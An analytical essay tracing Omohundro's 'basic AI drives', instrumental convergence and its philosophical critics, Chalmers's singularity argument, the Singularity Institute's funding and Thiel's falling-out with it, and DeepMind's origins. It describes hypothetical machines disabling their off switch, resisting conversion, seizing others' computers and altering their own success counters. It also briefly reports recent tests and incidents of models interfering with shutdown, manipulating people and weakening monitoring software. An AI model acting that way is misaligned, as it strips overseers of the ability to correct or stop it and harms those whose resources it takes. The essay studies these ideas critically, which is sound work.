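Most AI systems in 2007 did not act like expected-utility maximisers, but Omohundro argued that they would come to do so because inconsistency wastes resources. Everything a machine does uses space, time, matter and energy, and a machine with inconsistent preferences can waste them. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles forever. Inconsistent beliefs about probabilities are similarly wasteful, because a clever bookmaker can offer a set of bets that each look acceptable but together lose money whatever happens. A theorem in economics establishes that an agent without any such weakness must behave as though it maximises expected utility.

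Omohundro argued that evolution removes only the weaknesses that animals encounter. He recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew into it for hours every day for a month. A machine that studies its own design would look for such weaknesses before they caused it harm, and would have an incentive to remove them. He concluded that self-improvement pushes a machine towards the rational agent of economic theory, whatever design engineers start with.

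Suppose the chess machine expects to win 1,000 games a year for ten years, so its future is worth 10,000 wins.

- Its owners have a 50% chance of switching it off tomorrow for good. If it does nothing, it can expect about 5,000 wins. If it spends a month disabling the switch, it loses about 80 wins and can expect roughly 9,900.
- By spending the first year rewriting its algorithms, it could win 1,300 games in each of the other nine. That makes 11,700 wins, so it rewrites them.
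- The owners want to convert it to playing checkers. The converted machine would win no chess games, and the present machine rates futures by chess games, so the conversion looks about as bad as being destroyed.
- A second computer would bring 100 more wins a year. The machine has reason to take it unless doing so costs more than 1,000 wins, and its utility function has no entry for whose computer it is.

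Omohundro argued that a machine could protect itself without fearing death, disliking its owners or being programmed for self-protection, and he imagined a programmer's surprise at finding this behavior. In the talk he sorted such tendencies into four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. He called them drives because an agent will follow them unless it has an explicit payoff for not doing so. Acquisition worried him most. He said that somebody could build a chess machine and find that "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship", because most of the matter and energy is in space.

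He also saw possible benefits in these drives. The drive for resources might lead machines to build fusion reactors, and the drive for creativity might lead them to music or love. He described a peaceful way for a weak machine to protect itself from a strong one, which he called energy encryption. The weak machine scrambles its stored energy so that only it can unscramble it, and throws away the key if the strong one attacks, so the strong one does better by trading.

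*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Memphis in March 2008, later stated the argument more fully. It argues that harmless goals are not enough to make an AI system harmless, and it discusses goals at greater length than the talk did. A system that expects to rewrite itself many times has reason to state its goals clearly, so that later versions don't drift, and to protect both the goals and the instruments that measure whether it is achieving them.

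How a machine's success is measured matters because the machine could alter the measurement. A chess machine, for example, presumably keeps a count of its wins in memory. In the conference presentation *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) pointed out that a machine built to maximize this count would increase the number directly and stop playing. If its utility function instead refers to games won in the world, changing the count does not increase its utility.

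He listed three exceptions to goal protection, all of which he considered odd:

- A machine might have a goal about its own goal, such as wanting the utility function stored inside it to read zero.
- A machine short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use.
- A machine in a conflict might add a taste for revenge to its own goals, and show the change to its enemies as a deterrent. Omohundro credited this one to Carl Shulman, whose comments had led him to expand the paper.

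Omohundro thought it was hopeless for engineers to forbid self-improvement, because a capable machine would treat a barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build a second machine to do the work, or run new code on top of the old. He preferred to choose the machine's goals well, and showed the San Francisco audience a list of human values that might go into a utility function. Yudkowsky raised a difficulty with this at the same summit. He asked the audience to imagine the ancient Greeks building AIs with ancient Greek values, which Bailey took to mean machines that would have vetoed the abolition of slavery. If Omohundro was right that machines protect their goals, a mistake in the first version might be permanent, even if everyone involved meant well.

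### From drives to instrumental convergence

In 2012 Bostrom restated the idea in the form most researchers now use. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, lists the usual five: preserving itself, keeping its present goals, improving its own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. It gives the example of an agent that only calculates digits of pi, which would still have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove anyone who threatened it.

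Bostrom's version of the thesis is simpler than Omohundro's. Its definition does not mention self-improvement, so it can apply to a machine that never rewrites itself. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This contradicts the reply that a very intelligent machine would realise that chess does not justify killing people. Yudkowsky had held a similar view when he founded the institute. Bostrom's 2014 book brought both theses to a much larger audience.

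The summit played a modest part in this history. Omohundro told the San Francisco audience that he had already written a paper with the mathematics in an appendix, so the invitation did not produce the idea. Researchers today cite the 2008 conference paper, published in proceedings that Goertzel co-edited, rather than the talk. The summit gave Omohundro a large audience about five months before that paper appeared, but nothing suggests that he would have kept the idea to himself otherwise.

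### What the argument assumes

Omohundro was surprised by how angry his argument made people. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) describes listeners who stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others said the argument applied only to evolved creatures, only to emotional ones, or only to systems built on logic. He responded by reducing it to a sentence that his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends: if you want to play good chess, and you can't play any when you're off, you should try not to be turned off. None of the objections he listed refutes that sentence, but it relies on several unstated assumptions, which the better objections challenge.

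One assumption of Omohundro's argument is that the machine has a goal. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a sceptical blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, took him to be saying that AIs of the kind we already have are "goal seeking systems" whose goals always justify the means. Ordinary chess programs don't fit that description. They search through board positions, which don't include a power switch, and they have never tried to protect themselves. Omohundro's machine, by contrast, chooses among actions in the physical world by predicting their effects, and it would act the same way whether or not it "really" wanted anything. GiveWell later asked the institute whether anyone needs to build that kind of machine, contrasting tools with agents.

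The largest assumption is that the machine has one utility function that stays the same. Omohundro's theorem supports this less than it appears to, because it shows only that a consistent agent behaves *as though* it maximises some utility function, and almost any behaviour fits some function. A robot that always lets people switch it off is consistent if it values obedience above everything else. The drives follow only if we also assume that the function is about something like chess games, covers the distant future, and leaves out nearly everything else.

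It is also doubtful that training removes every inconsistency. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of the argument that enough optimisation must turn any agent into an expected utility maximiser, even though the paper adopts expected utility as a working assumption and defends part of the convergence thesis.

Philosophers have also disputed the claim that rational agents protect their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent can abandon a goal without ever failing to take the means to a goal it has at the time. Suppose the chess machine does everything it can to win until noon, then gives up chess. After noon it no longer has the goal of winning, so it was never irrational in how it pursued its goals.

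One reply on the LessWrong page for *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is that people will probably build AIs that judge the whole future by their present values. At time 0, such an agent maximises the expected sum of V₀(s_t) over all later times *t*, where V₀ represents its values at time 0 and s_t is the state of the world at time *t*. It will refuse to give up chess at noon, because the futures in which it does so contain fewer chess games. I think this reply works for agents of that design. But it implies that these machines protect their goals because of how they are designed, rather than simply because they are rational, and engineers have at least some control over design.

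### From useful to catastrophic

Suppose power really is useful for nearly every goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this is still a long way from machines taking over. He separates three claims:

1. Some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those things.
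3. They will probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom moves from the first claim to the second in a single sentence, and the argument for catastrophe needs the third. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and fairness. An agent with several values might not sacrifice the others to gain another means of achieving one of them. Omohundro's chess machine lacks this restraint only because he gave it a single value.

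Sharadin (2024) addresses the same gap differently in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, which philosophers have explained either by probability or by how well the action fits the goal. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the frightening conclusion, and that accepting either one weakens it.

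Defenders of these arguments have tried to support them with mathematics. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments compelling but mainly philosophical, and offer a formal model of an agent that moves resources between regions of its world. The best-known result, from Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, compares how many ways of assigning rewards make each choice best. Suppose a machine can either shut down or go through a door that leads to three other end states. If four different rewards are assigned to the four states in every possible order, shutdown is best in only a quarter of the cases. More generally, for most ways of assigning rewards, the best policy keeps more options open, and shutdown closes all of them.

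Thorstad answers this argument with a thought experiment. Suppose engineers add a "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a machine can enter but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the real world does, so by the same counting most machines should enter it. Either this is an easy solution to the whole problem, or a clever machine will notice that Dreamland's states are much alike, in which case the number of options is a poor guide to what a machine will do. He adds that having many ways to harm an old woman at a crossing, and only one way to help her, doesn't make a decent person more likely to harm her. Nor does training pick a machine's values at random.

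I think this is the most damaging objection to the counting theorems, but it weakens Omohundro's original argument less, because that argument did not rely on counting goals. He needed only a machine whose goal concerns one thing in the world and gives no weight to the rest. We would have to study training to learn whether it produces such machines.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis on an agent whose desires are selected at random. According to Thorstad and Tarsney's account of the finished work, he found some convergent tendencies, including a bias towards keeping options open, but not a general drive for power. Disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options, since it would leave fewer other agents to interact with.

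Tarsney rescues more of the thesis. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and proves that on several definitions of "larger" a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. He also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of positions. Take four possible outcomes and two kinds of power:

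- With veto power, the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three each have a probability of 1/3.
- With steering power, it raises one outcome to 1/2, and the others each have 1/6.

An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 for steering. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless prefers steering, which gives it 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the veto. We can't predict which position an agent will seek without knowing how many of the outcomes would satisfy it.

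The uncertainty shrinks as the power an agent could gain grows. Every agent that maximises expected utility benefits from being able to bring about any outcome, so Tarsney expects convergence to matter most for machines with a good chance of near-absolute power. It is much less useful for predicting behaviour in a world of many rivals, where grabbing for power is risky. At the 2007 summit, the engineer J. Storrs Hall passed on a similar thought from the economist Robin Hanson. According to Bailey, Hall said that corporations are superhuman psychopaths we already live with, and that we are not all dead partly because outsiders audit their books. Omohundro had also compared the machines he described to corporations, but as a warning.

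Omohundro's argument therefore still holds as an argument about incentives. It does not prove that self-improving AI will lead to disaster, and he did not claim that it did. In 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that giving machines human values is extremely hard, only that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

Tests and incidents in 2025 and 2026 provided some evidence from working systems. In staged tests, some language models interfered with their shutdown mechanism or tried to manipulate people who planned to replace them. Outside such scenarios, developers reported agents that got around restrictions, weakened the software that monitored them or broke into other organisations' computers during fairly ordinary tasks. Nobody gave these models an explicit utility function, so Omohundro was right that the behaviour does not depend on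 one particular design.

But the incidents look more like reckless persistence with a task than like a machine guarding one goal for years and gathering resources to serve it. Tests also put models in contrived situations, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. There is much stronger evidence that models try to get around obstacles to a task than that they have a general desire for power. The incidents also weaken one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons, but a model can explain why an action is wrong and still take a bad shortcut when it acts as an agent.

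### A period, or nine years

Other speakers in 2007 disagreed that there would be a sudden explosion, or were less gloomy about it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a talk that MIRI lists as "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". If machines improve over decades, people will meet weak machines that protect themselves clumsily before anyone builds strong ones that do it well, and engineers can learn from the failures. If the explosion takes days, they may have no chance to recover from the first serious failure. Brooks's view does not refute Omohundro's argument, since Omohundro's chess machine has the same incentives at any speed, but those incentives are much less dangerous if improvement is slow. The evidence so far favours Brooks, since developers have been able to study misbehaving agents and change them, although a slow start doesn't rule out a sudden jump later.

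Goertzel expected the change to be quick and hoped it would be good. His talk was titled "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". No AGI of any kind had appeared by the end of 2016, nine years later. The forecast is hard to judge because it depended on effort, and Goertzel could fairly say that the world had not tried hard enough. Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., set no such condition when he told the summit that AIs would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years and quite likely in less than five". Kurzweil's deadline of 2030 has not yet passed.

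Goertzel planned to raise AIs like children. According to Bailey, Goertzel's company Novamente was building virtual babies and pets for online worlds such as Second Life, where people would play with them and teach them how to behave. The babies could increase their own intelligence without limit, and Bailey wondered what would happen if one became superintelligent with the emotional and moral stability of a teenage boy. Omohundro's argument strengthens this worry, because a young machine that depends on people has good reason to be pleasant to them whatever its goals are. Its teachers could not easily tell whether it had learned to care about people or only that being pleasant was useful.

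### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, gave the explosion argument its most careful form. In a footnote to *The Singularity* (2010), he writes that an invitation to the 2009 summit spurred him to think further about the subject. The summit did not start his interest in such ideas, which dated from his student days. Still, his case is better evidence of influence than Omohundro's, because he named the invitation in print, within a year or so, as a reason for the work.

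He defines three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

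The conclusion is that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is very cautious by the standards of the summits. Every line of the argument also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

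Chalmers offered two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and we will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware and distrusted forecasts based on computing speed. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

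The second premise, that human-level AI will lead to AI+, holds if the method used to create human-level AI can easily be improved, as most software can. Biological reproduction is a method that can't be improved this way, since it creates human-level intelligence but better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Copying brains has a similar limit, because a more faithful copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Chalmers thinks such copies would at least speed up the search for a better method.

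The third premise contains what Chalmers calls the argument's "most crucial assumption", the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the returns diminish, in the pattern Chalmers gives, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, there is no explosion. Each machine is still more intelligent than its designer, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

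Good's original argument doesn't settle which story is true. A machine better than us at design could make a better machine than we could, but how much better is an empirical question. Intelligence might also have an upper limit, or have little to do with skill at design. Chalmers notes that the thesis need not hold everywhere, only for one type of system over enough steps to reach superintelligence. This narrower claim is easier to believe, but that isn't evidence that it's true. Yudkowsky later wrote a long paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, on the returns from using intelligence to produce more intelligence, and in its last section he calls the subject an open problem.

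Another critic, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, complained in an article for IEET that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk presenting the argument. Chalmers does define them in the published version, but only by comparison, and he assumes at first that intelligence is a single measurable thing. He then drops that assumption and requires only a self-amplifying ability, such as programming, and a link between it and something we care about, such as scientific skill. That link may not hold in every case. Better programmers might build better scientists, but it is much less clear that they would build happier or wiser beings. Chalmers's article drew 26 contributions to a symposium, and he replied to them.

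His three premises establish at most that superintelligence is coming, not what it will do. Omohundro's argument bears on its behavior and on one of the defeaters. If goal-seeking machines have reason to improve themselves, they are unlikely to stop for lack of interest. But they also have reason to protect their goals, and a machine might decline to build a successor if it couldn't be sure the successor would share them, which is the problem Yudkowsky wanted people to solve first.

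## Who paid for the Singularity Institute and its summits

The Singularity Institute was funded mainly by donations. Peter Thiel was its best-known donor and probably its largest. The institute grew more worried about AI during the years he funded it, and he later complained that it had turned against technology.

### Gifts up to 2009

The institute was tiny when Thiel first helped it. It had about $32,000 at the end of 2004, according to *SIAI*, a donor's analysis of its tax filings. In the winter of 2005–06, Thiel offered to match other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to $100,000. The institute kept using matching offers for years. Such an offer makes a $100 donation worth $200 to the charity, provided the matching donor would not have given the money anyway.

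A larger drive followed in May 2007, with a target of $400,000. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) named only Thiel as its backer, but the institute's own appeal, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), thanked "our matching fund donors" in the plural. The filings show that in 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, a total of $323,000. Thiel's 39% share of that total is easy to overestimate because he was far more famous than the other two.

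In 2008 the institute spent more than it took in, using up part of the previous year's surplus. In 2009 it received $631,794, and a contractor with access to its accounts stole $118,803, nearly a fifth of the year's receipts. The institute had about $170,000 left at the end of the year, around 40% less than it would have had without the theft. Police at first put the loss at about $51,000. The institute pressed criminal charges, and board members began checking its bank transactions themselves. One commenter on *SIAI* found it "totally embarrassing" that a group trying to protect humanity had failed to protect itself from such an ordinary risk.

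### Gifts and salaries from 2010

The figures are better from 2010 onwards because ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives the main entries from each year's filing. "Programme income" below is mostly from the summits, though in 2011 and 2012 it may include fees from the institute's rationality courses.

| Year | Gifts | Programme income | Sales of assets | Total spending |
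|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,000 | $159,000 | none | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $282,000 | none | $956,000 |
| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 | $332,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 | $366,000 | $702,000 |

In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell asked the institute's staff about its finances. They estimated that it had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, or 36% to 50% of the total.

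This is probably too high. Karnofsky's notes describe the figures as rough, and the institute's 2010 filing reports income of $915,000, well above the top of the range. If Thiel's $250,000 all arrived in 2010, it made up 33% of the gifts and 27% of total income. That is still a large share for one donor, but the institute could have survived a year without it. Its 2010 surplus was $270,000, so it would have roughly broken even, though after the theft it would have had very little to fall back on.

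Most of the money went to staff and visiting fellows. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000 and Salamon $36,000, a total of $226,000 for four full-time staff in one of the most expensive parts of the United States. The 2009 filing lists Yudkowsky at about $95,000, but he explained that the payroll company had paid his January 2010 salary a month early. The visiting fellows programme cost another $15,000 a month. Fellows got room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month. Staff told Karnofsky that the programme had almost paid for itself in donations.

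The institute also sought donations through matching offers. On the last day of a $100,000 matching drive, in February 2010, it was still $11,840 short, and Khan (2010) urged readers to close the gap in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*. Late that year Thiel invited wealthy people in Silicon Valley to an evening for eight unusual charities, including the institute, and offered to match up to $1,000 per guest for each charity. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* estimated that about 200 people came, so Thiel's match for the institute could have been at most about $200,000. Another of the eight was Singularity University, which bought the summit two years later.

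Over the following winter Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans backed a $125,000 match. A second $125,000 match, in the summer of 2011, had 19 backers, among them Zahra, Cartmell, Evans and a member of the institute's own staff. One donor to that appeal gave $5,100, everything in their bank account. By December 2012, eight people were backing a $115,000 match, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Thiel is not among the backers listed for summer 2011 or December 2012. He may still have been giving, because his foundation's gifts eventually came to more than $1.6 million, and the known sums for 2006, 2007 and 2010 add up to less than a third of that.

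MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists ten donors who have given at least $500,000 since 2000. Thiel's foundation, Tallinn and Evans were donors during the summit years. Several of the others, who made their money in cryptocurrency, gave later, as did the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In 2021 alone MIRI received $25.8 million in gifts, nearly seven times its total for 2010 to 2013. The donors of the summit years kept a small organisation going, but most of the money it has received came from other donors.

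### What the summits cost and earned

The 2006 summit at Stanford was free to attend. The next one cost $101,577 to run, according to *SIAI*, and the only available estimate of its ticket income is about $50,000. Donors must have covered the remaining $50,000 or so, unless sponsors did.

Income from tickets and sponsors rose roughly in line with costs as the summits grew, and 2010 was the first year with a surplus. The staff told Karnofsky that the summit was "(slightly)" revenue-positive. The Singularity Institute wrote in its August 2011 plan that the summit was "beginning to yield a profit".

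Nobody published the size of this surplus, but it can't have been large. The institute's programme income in 2010 was $159,000, before the cost of the hall, the food and the speakers' travel. If a tenth of that was left over, which is a guess, the summit made about $16,000, enough to run the fellows programme for a month. Willey organised the summits on a salary of $50,000, and counting half of that as a conference cost might well have turned the surplus into a loss.

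With a surplus, the event no longer needed subsidies from donors, so any publicity or recruits it brought in were free. That was SIAI's main argument for the summits, and financially it is a good one. But the summits did not pay for research on any noticeable scale. The 2011 plan assumed that they could keep growing without extra funds, but it included two more full-time researchers only in a more ambitious budget that needed another $500,000 a year in donations. Even a profitable conference could strain the institute's finances, because the institute had to rent the venue before much of the income arrived. The plan proposed lines of credit to deal with "recurring cash-flow pinches" from rent and payroll.

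Selling the summit brought in much more than running it had. According to the newsletter, most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". The newsletter did not give the price, but the filings record $698,000 from sales of assets in 2012 and 2013, after none in the previous two years. Other assets, such as donated shares, could account for some of this. If most of it came from the summit, the sale finally made the conference a source of substantial funding for alignment research.

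Gifts then rose by about a third in 2013, the first year without a summit, so the institute evidently did not need an annual conference to keep its existing donors interested. It may have needed one to find them, but the filings don't show whether it did.

### Did donors steer the agenda?

In 2011 a commenter on *SIAI* who knew the institute's affairs wrote that its board had recently changed a good deal and now consisted of "three major recent donors", Vassar and Yudkowsky. With three of the five votes, the donors could approve a budget or replace the executive director. The institute seems to have seen the problem, since its August 2011 plan called for five independent board members and a published conflict-of-interest policy. Donors still stayed on the board. In 2014 the chairman was Evans and the treasurer was Kevin Fischer, both of whom had backed the matches of 2011 and 2012, and Evans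 was still a member in 2024.

The donors on the board were in charge while the institute moved from running events to doing mathematics, so they at least accepted the change, but it is much harder to show that they caused it. People who gave large sums to an obscure charity for Friendly AI presumably already wanted research on it, and Yudkowsky had been asking for money to do that research since before most of them arrived. Some donors also did research themselves. Mihály Barasz, a Google employee who helped fund the December 2012 match, had spent a week that November working on a mathematical problem with Yudkowsky and two others at the institute's office.

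Thiel is the better test of whether money set the institute's agenda, because he wanted something different. He had told the 2009 summit that a Singularity that came too slowly might be the most dangerous outcome of all, and in 2010 he was paying for perhaps a third of the institute's work. If his money had set the agenda, the institute should have become keener on speed. Instead, it added "safe" to its stated purpose that year. In February 2011 its staff told Karnofsky that they avoided publishing work useful for building AGI, because helping others build one might "work directly against our mission". They wanted a friendly AI to exist before an unfriendly one, and thought that building it might one day cost several million dollars a year.

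Thiel had more visible influence over the summits. MIRI counts him as a co-founder of the conference. In 2007 he was its master of ceremonies and gave a talk on financial markets, and in 2009 he spoke about wages, credit and stagnation. Few speakers with so little to say about how AI works got so much time, though he may have earned those invitations as a well-known investor. His money and fame probably made the summits broader and more hopeful than the institute's own research.

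Kurzweil, who joined the board in 2007, had a similar effect, though he was not known as a large donor. The institute needed famous optimists to fill a hall, whoever was paying.

### Thiel's break with the institute

The blog post *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes Thiel's account of the Singularity Institute at the Oxford Union in January 2023. Thiel recalled that the institute had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", with a little care taken along the way. By 2015, when he got back in touch with people there, they no longer seemed to him to be pushing AI as fast, and the institute had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He said it had gone from transhumanism to something "Luddite". As evidence, he cited an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment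 problem and should at least try to die with more dignity.

Some of this is right. The institute originally aimed to bring about the Singularity quickly, and in 2006 its website still had the old sentence about accelerating its arrival. Thiel could easily have read it before he first donated. Yudkowsky went from planning to build a superintelligence to opposing anyone's attempt to build one, and a donor who had paid for the first plan had some reason to feel that he had backed a different project.

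But Thiel put the change several years too late. In April 2006, a month before Thiel moderated the first summit, Emerson said that an intelligence explosion was more likely to go badly than well. The fundraising appeal of May 2007, which advertised Thiel as its backer, described AI as an urgent challenge, "the opportunity and the risk". Emerson's press release that August, which announced Thiel as master of ceremonies, described the institute as existing "for the study of safe advanced AI". Salamon opened the 2009 summit, where Thiel spoke, by arguing that an uncontrolled explosion would kill everyone. In the same Oxford talk, Thiel himself remembered people saying around 2003 that such a computer would be dangerous and that they would have to work hard to make it friendly.

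The institute's view of the danger from advanced AI therefore changed less during Thiel's years as a donor than its view of what to do about it. In 2006 and 2011, it still hoped that careful people could build such an AI first. Thiel could support that plan without sharing the fear behind it, because the plan was still to build the AI. Once Yudkowsky decided that nobody knew how to build it safely, the same fear led him to favor stopping, and he and Thiel no longer had a plan they could both support.

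Thiel's language has since become much stronger, though he conceded on a podcast in 2024 that effective altruists were winning the arguments about AI. In a San Francisco lecture in September 2025, he described the Antichrist of our century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and, according to SpaceDaily, as "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* reported Yudkowsky's dry reply that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider this compatible with conventional Christian belief.

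By July 2026 Thiel had published a more careful version in an essay for the journal *First Things*. He casts AI safety researchers as "legionnaires", who have no evil intentions but help to build the treaties and regulators that a future tyrant would need (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*). Thiel has applied the idea to more and more people. At a festival in Aspen that summer, he said that Pope Leo XIV, who had called for rules on AI, was unwittingly working for China's communists (Walters, 2026, *Peter Thiel in Aspen*). In closed talks in Nashville in October, he added Barack Obama. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, wrote that Thiel treated regulation as a step towards a "one world government".

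His theology rests on an argument he was already making in New York in 2009. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary written for effective altruists, starts the argument with the claims that the Antichrist will promise peace and safety but create a stagnant global state, and that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. It would follow that people who slow AI down for the sake of safety are helping the Antichrist.

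Without the Antichrist, Thiel's fear is close to the "crunch" that Bostrom classed with extinction at the 2006 summit, so it is respectable by the standards of the people he attacks. But a crunch is a permanent halt to progress, and Thiel needs some reason to expect that a delay of some years, while researchers work out how to control a machine, would lead to one. He also has to compare the risk of a tyrant with the risk from the machines themselves, which he doesn't reduce by calling the people who worry about it legionnaires.

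Lichtenberg suspects a simpler, financial motive, since Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles anyone who might regulate Thiel's companies. Money may well play a part, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Tallinn invested in DeepMind, as Thiel did, and came to the opposite conclusion.

### Tallinn

The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for somebody with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, could not find one, and started donating. The staff were trying to impress a charity evaluator, and a few days of conversations in one region is not an exhaustive search. The story still shows that Tallinn supported the institute because he believed its argument about the danger, so he had no reason to feel betrayed when it took the danger more seriously.

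Tallinn later co-founded two other organisations concerned with existential risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Thiel began giving to the Singularity Institute earlier and, at least in 2010, probably gave it more, but Tallinn continued to support the field.

Tallinn was already a donor by February 2011 and spoke at the New York summit that October, so speaking at a summit did not win him over. He may have attended an earlier one, but according to the staff, the failure to find a rebuttal persuaded him.

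## DeepMind's founders at the 2010 summit

Two speakers at the San Francisco summit in August 2010 were about to start a company to build AGI. Demis Hassabis was a neuroscientist who had earlier designed video games, and Shane Legg was a New Zealander who worked on the mathematics of intelligence. They had met at University College London. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, an investigation for the magazine *1843*, the company first appeared in public on the opening slide of Hassabis's talk, which showed a blue logo with the name DeepMind. Hassabis officially founded the company three months later, on 15 November, with Legg and a friend from his school days, Mustafa Suleyman.

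If the summits changed the course of AI anywhere, it was probably here, because Hassabis used the conference to reach his first big investor.

### The brain's software

Hassabis told the audience that researchers had been taking two routes to AGI and that both were mistaken. One group had tried to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need, but the brain was too subtle for that. Another was trying to copy the brain's physical networks, a task he compared to mapping every star in the universe. He thought this group was also working at the wrong level, like someone who studies a computer's transistors to learn how Microsoft Excel works. He proposed to find out how the brain processes information and to write machine-learning programs that use similar methods.

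He had explained the plan two days earlier in an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He was most interested in how perceptions become concepts. Machine learning had no good way to get from images to an abstract idea, such as what a city is. Brain scans and recordings from single cells might show how people do it, and engineers could then write a version for silicon that need not resemble neurons. He expected that copying the brain's wiring would take at least 50 more years to produce AGI.

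Hassabis used sleep as an example in his talk. Recent studies suggested that the sleeping brain replays the day's experiences and draws general principles from them, and he wanted AI to do the same. DeepMind's game-playing programs later learned partly by replaying their own experience. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had proposed replay for learning machines in 1992, so neuroscience was more a reason for DeepMind to take the method seriously than the source of it.

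The larger bet on brain-inspired algorithms has held up less well. Today's language models can explain what a city is, but their design draws rather little on brain scans. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is the fullest history of DeepMind. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the book, the company underestimated around 2019 how much AI would gain from scale, and fell behind for a while.

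### Legg's measure of intelligence

Legg's talk was about how to measure the intelligence of any agent, whether human, animal or machine. It built on a definition that he had published with his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, who had spoken at the 2009 summit. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

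Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning any task that a computer could simulate. The environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment and is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

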